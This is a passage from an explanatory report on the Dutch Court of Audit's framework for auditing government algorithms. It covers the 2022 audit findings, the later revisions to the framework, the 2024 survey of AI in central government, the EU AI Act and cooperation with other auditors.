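This is a good answer to the organisations that objected to the IT requirements, but it does not settle the police's objection, because a law can exist without applying to them. Even if the police were right about the GDPR, that would mainly affect the privacy findings, and they would still have to explain the missing bias checks and the weak IT controls.

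### What a pass means

The justice minister also told parliament that the Court had not evaluated CAS, but had tested the controls around it. That describes the method accurately, and it is equally true of the algorithms that passed. The Court said its assessment was meant to detect potential weaknesses. A pass means that the auditors found adequate measures against the main risks, not that they measured how often the algorithm was wrong or whether its mistakes fell more heavily on some groups.

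One example is the algorithm for welfare payments, which compares government files and alerts a municipality if, say, someone appears to receive welfare in two places at once. It passed the audit. But when members of parliament asked how often these alerts were correct, the government replied in the Tweede Kamer document that it had no figures on this, or on how often municipalities followed them up.

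The Court gave the same verdict to the algorithm that assesses fitness to drive, although the evidence for it was better. According to the same answers, periodic sample checks of its decisions had found no faults, and a person always reviewed a case before anyone lost the right to drive.

A fail is also only limited evidence of harm. The government stressed that the Court had found residual risks rather than actual problems, and said it knew of no incidents caused by poor IT management of algorithms. But an organisation that does not check for bias is unlikely to learn of incidents involving bias.

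CAS shows why controls alone cannot establish whether an algorithm discriminates. The Court was concerned that closer policing of some neighbourhoods might have skewed the system's historical data, much as in its example of cohabitation fraud. The police had tried to prevent this by relying mainly on citizens' reports instead of officers' own observations.

This is a sensible precaution, but citizens can be biased too. They may be quicker to report teenagers in some neighbourhoods than in others, which matters because 71 local police teams were using CAS to predict youth nuisance. The minister acknowledged that reports might contain unintended bias. In June 2022, the minister had written in answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2022) that the Court could not draw a conclusion about discrimination without examining the algorithm more closely, and had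 asked the police to check the model and data for bias again.

To find out, someone has to examine the data and the outcomes. Random samples can help, and the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends them for systems that profile people or select them for checks. If inspectors investigate only the people an algorithm flags, they learn nothing about the errors it misses. If they also investigate some people at random, they can compare the algorithm's selections with the rest of the population.

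Inspectors can also find faults in an algorithm itself. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the justice ministry's inspectors criticised the probation service for assessing the risk of reoffending with algorithms full of errors.

There are still good reasons to audit controls. A test of outcomes describes an algorithm at one moment, and its results can become outdated when the data, the law or the code changes. Regular monitoring and proper change management make the organisation more likely to notice when this happens. But a working control is only indirect evidence of fair outcomes, so an auditor who wants to know whether an algorithm discriminates needs to test its outcomes as well as audit its controls.

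### The cost of stopping an algorithm

The Court also argued that switching off an algorithm can do harm. Its main example was a risk-classification model that the benefits office had used since April 2013 to select applications for manual checks. The office sent its staff the applications with the highest predicted risk of errors, limiting the number to what they could handle. It stopped using the model in July 2020 because the model did not meet the GDPR's requirements. No DPIA adequately described the privacy risks and the measures against them.

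The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office had broken the law by using nationality in the model, and called this discriminatory. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that Amnesty International also said the model had discriminated against parents in the childcare benefits affair, and that the parents had no effective remedy. The Court did not include the model among the nine it audited because the model was no longer in use. If the Court had applied the 2022 rule, the inadequate DPIA and the use of nationality would probably have been enough to fail it.

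The Court of Audit said that without the model, the benefits office needed more people to check applications. This is plausible, but the Court gave no figures on how well the model had found errors, so it is hard to say how much the office lost. Instead of using a discriminatory algorithm, the office could have checked every application by hand, selected applications at random, or built a model without nationality.

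The enterprise agency's risk model is stronger evidence that stopping an algorithm can cause problems. The agency received 722,000 applications and requests under the pandemic scheme and decided 71% of them within three weeks. The government estimated that achieving similar results without the model would have taken about 252,000 extra hours, with more than 400 additional full-time staff in the busiest weeks. The model was one of the six algorithms that failed the audit, but the agency argued that switching it off would leave some businesses without support or in prolonged financial uncertainty. Since its main shortcomings were in IT controls, it made sense to fix them while the payments continued. The case for continuing would be much weaker if the model itself were selecting people unlawfully.

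## Revisions, and use by government and other auditors

After six of the nine algorithms failed the 2022 audit, members of parliament asked whether anyone had considered revising the framework. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the State Secretary said only the Court could decide this, because it chooses its own standards. The Court had already edited the questions for its 2022 report, although it described them there as the framework it had developed a year earlier.

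### What changed in 2022

The Court of Audit printed the 2021 questions without numbers. In 2022 it numbered them from 1.01 to 4.16 and renamed the group on IT general controls "IT beheer" (IT management). It also edited the questions, but both tables contain the same 63 pairs of risks and questions, in the same order and with the same labels for ethical principles.

Most of the edits only make the wording clearer. For example, the 2022 table explains what a hyperparameter is. A few affect what auditors check, or how they should read the answer:

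| Number | 2021 wording, in short | 2022 wording, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | Does monitoring cover at least availability, performance, security, compliance with current law, and outsourcing? | Does the organisation monitor the algorithm, for example its availability, performance and compliance with current law? |
| 2.21 (risk) | The quality of the prediction is in order | The quality of the prediction is not in order |
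| 3.10 | Is there no discrimination through the data and model? | Is there discrimination through the data and model? |
| 4.15 | Can the organisation restore the algorithm? | Can the organisation restore the algorithm and the data? |

The minimum list in question 1.08 became a set of examples that left out security and outsourcing. This change is hard to explain, because in the same report the Algemene Rekenkamer recommended continuous monitoring of agreements with outside parties. Question 1.07 still covers the agreements, but not whether anyone checks that the supplier keeps to them.

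The new wording of question 3.10 could cause mistakes. In 2021 a "yes" meant that there was no discrimination, so an organisation that copies its old "yes" into the new table will report that there is.

The Court also changed the introduction to the table. In 2021 it wrote that the size of the risks depends on how advanced the techniques are and on the algorithm's impact on citizens. In 2022 it mentioned only the impact, as one factor among others. This fits that year's results, in which simple algorithms also failed.

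The Court also publishes the framework on its website. In December 2025, the newest dated source listed there was from 2020, and the list did not include the EU's 2024 AI Act. This suggests that the Court has not substantially revised the framework since the 2022 edits.

The Court released the 2021 table under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy and adapt the table for non-commercial purposes if they credit the Court, indicate what they changed, and share any adapted version under the same licence. A municipality can turn the table into its own checklist without asking the Court. A firm needs permission to sell a product based on the text, but its auditors can still ask a client whether it tests for bias, because the licence doesn't cover the ideas in the text. The licence notice appears in the 2021 report but not in the colophon of the 2022 report.

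### Algorithms in the annual audits

After 2022, the Court examined algorithms as part of its yearly audits of the ministries. Szabó (2025), then State Secretary for the Interior, told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* that the Court was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years. He could not name them because the Court had identified them only to the organisations involved.

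In 2023, members of parliament asked the Netherlands Court of Audit to estimate what percentage of central government's algorithms failed its criteria. The court audits three algorithms a year, which is far too few for such an estimate, particularly when nobody knows how many algorithms there are.

For its audit of 2025, the Court examined algorithms at Customs and the police. It published the results in May 2026, under Pieter Duisenberg, Visser's successor as president. In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, the Court rated the policy on export controls as mediocre and called for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses for these checks.

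The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), which answers questions from parliament, gives more detail about the police algorithm iTrechter, which applies profiles to data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. In the profiles the Court examined, it found that the police had used objective information to justify the characteristics, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral characteristic puts a particular group at a disadvantage.

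The police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for iTrechter either. The Court considered the privacy risk partly under control, because the police wrote a justification for each profile and a public prosecutor reviewed it. All the profiles had a clear purpose, but for about half of them the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data or why less intrusive means would not be enough. Some of the software was so old that the police could not always show that ordinary security measures were in place. They plan to replace it.

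These answers do not mention the framework, so they do not show that the Court used all 63 questions. But they cover many of the same topics, and the weaknesses resemble those the Court found in the police's Crime Anticipation System in 2022. The police objected at the time that the GDPR did not apply to their data. This time the Court referred to the missing assessment without citing the GDPR.

The Court also checks some of the same controls without treating the system as an algorithm. In its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Court followed up on problems with access rights and changes in two systems that the prison service uses for forensic care. It also has a separate framework for the maintenance and replacement of IT systems. The Court may therefore find an algorithm's IT weaknesses in an audit that is not about algorithms.

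### The 2024 survey of AI

In October 2024 the Court published its survey of AI in central government. It asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using and those they had experimented with in the previous five years. All 70 responded, but three ministries shared one questionnaire, so the Court's figures cover 69 organisations.

The organisations listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were ongoing experiments. Another 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. Forty organisations used AI, but most had no more than three systems. The police had the most, with 23. About a third of the listed systems affected citizens or businesses directly, for example by selecting people for extra checks. For 42 of the 120 systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was performing as expected.

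The Algemene Rekenkamer asked about risk assessments for the 287 systems that were in use or under experiment:

| Had the organisation assessed the risks? | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Unknown | 74 | 26% |

This is the basis for the finding that more than half of the systems had no demonstrable risk assessment. Some organisations explained that an experiment was at too early a stage, or that the system used only public information. The first explanation is reasonable if the organisation assesses the risks before the system affects people. But a third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no assessment.

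The survey is an inventory, not a test against the framework. The Court relied on what organisations reported and did not check whether their lists were complete or their risk assessments adequate. It used a short format that excludes judgments and recommendations. A "yes" in the table could mean a thorough assessment or a quick scan.

The survey also covered a different set of systems, because the Court used the AI Act's definition of AI and took it to exclude simple systems with rules written by people. The decision trees for housing benefit and the state pension, which both failed in 2022, would not count. The 433 systems therefore cannot be compared with the 86 algorithms that ministries listed in 2020.

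Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the algorithm register, the public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. This understates the register's coverage, because many of the 433 were experiments or had ended. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those. Government policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish all AI systems with a significant impact, so most of the omissions did not yet break a rule. Still, citizens could not use the register to find out about most of the AI in government.

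### From audit questions to design requirements

Auditors usually examine an algorithm when it is already in use and a design fault can be expensive to fix. The Court therefore recommended in 2021 that ministries turn its audit questions into design requirements. For example, an auditor asks whether the developers kept their training and test data separate. The corresponding design requirement would be for developers to set the test data aside before they start training.

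In its reply to the Court of Audit, the cabinet promised to work on such requirements with the Court and the Central Government Audit Service, the government's internal auditor. It first wanted to examine how much time organisations would need. The Court answered that agreements on the use and monitoring of algorithms must be consistent, verifiable and more than voluntary. It added that its framework applied to every phase of an algorithm's life, including experiments.

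By October 2022, central government still had no common framework. The State Secretary told the Tweede Kamer that the Interior Ministry was writing an "implementation framework", and that the Court's framework was an important building block for it, as was the IAMA, an assessment of an algorithm's effects on human rights. When members of parliament asked how each ministry checked its algorithms against the Court's framework, the State Secretary referred to general IT standards and the planned implementation framework, but did not describe any check that used the Court's questions.

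The ministry published the implementation framework in June 2023 and later developed it into the Government Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules that public bodies must follow and the measures they can take. Its main users are therefore the people who build, buy and manage algorithms, whereas the Court's framework is for judging the result of their work.

Data quality is one part the ministry said it would adopt. Asked about bias in data, the State Secretary replied that the new document would draw on the audit models of the Court and the Central Government Audit Service, in which data quality plays an important role. In the Court's table, data quality includes whether the data contain undesirable bias and whether they are representative.

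The passport photo software gives a more concrete example of a design requirement. The auditor asks whether the organisation controls changes to the algorithm's code. Under the identity data office's change procedure, the supplier may not alter the algorithm in a new version without the office's knowledge, according to the letter the Netherlands Court of Audit published with its 2022 report. The supplier can follow this rule from the start, and an auditor can later check whether it did.

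Some organisations have said they use the Court's framework directly. In the 2022 answers, the government described the framework and the IAMA as important tools for the Tax Administration and the benefits office. It also announced an impact analysis of the migration directorate's search tool, based on the GDPR and the framework, although it disputed the Court's conclusions about that tool.

In the 2024 survey, the Algemene Rekenkamer listed its own framework among the instruments that organisations had used to assess AI risks, but did not report how many had used it. Privacy assessments were the most common instrument, and there was still no instrument for the whole of central government. One organisation had found the IAMA unsuitable for its system and made its own framework from the ministry's implementation framework.

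Many organisations also told the Court that a full assessment took a lot of time and that they did not know when it was good enough. One said that developers were spending time accounting for AI systems instead of building them, and that this could be paralysing. These complaints were about assessments in general, but the uncertainty about what is good enough applies to the Court's framework too, because the table sets no thresholds. Some organisations begin with a quick scan and do a full assessment only if the scan indicates a higher risk. This is a sensible way to save time, as long as the scan considers the effects on people as well as the technology.

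### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to public and private organisations. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as assessing who can receive benefits. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, transparency, accuracy and robustness. Many of the Court's questions are about the same topics, so an organisation that has documents to support its answers will already have some of the evidence it needs to show that it complies with the Act.

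The Court's framework does not cover everything the EU AI Act requires. Under the Act, public bodies that start using a high-risk system must assess its effects on fundamental rights, whereas the Court's auditors ask for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and pose only one direct question about discrimination. The Act also places most of its duties on the provider, usually the developer, while the framework requires a public body to show that it controls the risks whether it built the system or bought it. In the 2024 survey, organisations had developed 115 of the 287 current systems entirely by themselves, 17 of which they classified as high-risk, and had bought another 83 from outside suppliers.

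The framework also covers algorithms that fall outside the EU AI Act. If a simple decision tree does not count as AI, the Act's requirements do not apply to it, however many people depend on the outcome, but the Court can still use the framework to audit it.

The ban on certain uses took effect in February 2025. In the timetable the Algemene Rekenkamer published in 2024, the duties for new high-risk systems would begin in August 2026, and the government would have until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems it already used comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so organisations should check whether the August 2026 date still applies.

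The Court pointed out in its survey that the Act gives organisations a reason to understate their risks, because systems in the lower categories are subject to few or no extra requirements. It also found that three organisations had each put systems for comparing fingerprints in a different risk category (minimal, limited and high). These differences may be legitimate, since the category depends on what an organisation uses the system for, but an auditor should still check an organisation's own classification.

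### Other auditors

The Central Government Audit Service mostly worked alongside the Court rather than following it. It carried out a voluntary study of algorithms across several ministries, which the government published in June 2022, and the Tweede Kamer document refers to the two bodies' audit frameworks separately. The Court had drawn on the audit service's 2018 framework for IT general controls, among other sources.

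Local government also influenced the Court. The same list of sources includes Amsterdam's model contract terms for municipalities that buy algorithms. In April 2021, Rotterdam's audit office published *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), which warned that the city's algorithms could produce biased outcomes. When members of parliament asked about the report, the government told the Tweede Kamer that such research was important. The report came out less than three months after the Court's framework, so Rotterdam's auditors probably did most of their work without the framework. A year later, the Court cited news coverage of the Rotterdam findings as one of the concerns behind its own audit of nine algorithms.

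Poland's Supreme Audit Office has put the English edition of the Algemene Rekenkamer's 2021 report on its website, but this is not evidence that Polish auditors have used the framework in an audit. The Court has also worked with the audit offices of Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom on *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a white paper for public auditors. The five offices published the first version in late 2020, before the Dutch framework came out, so their cooperation does not show that the other four adopted the framework.
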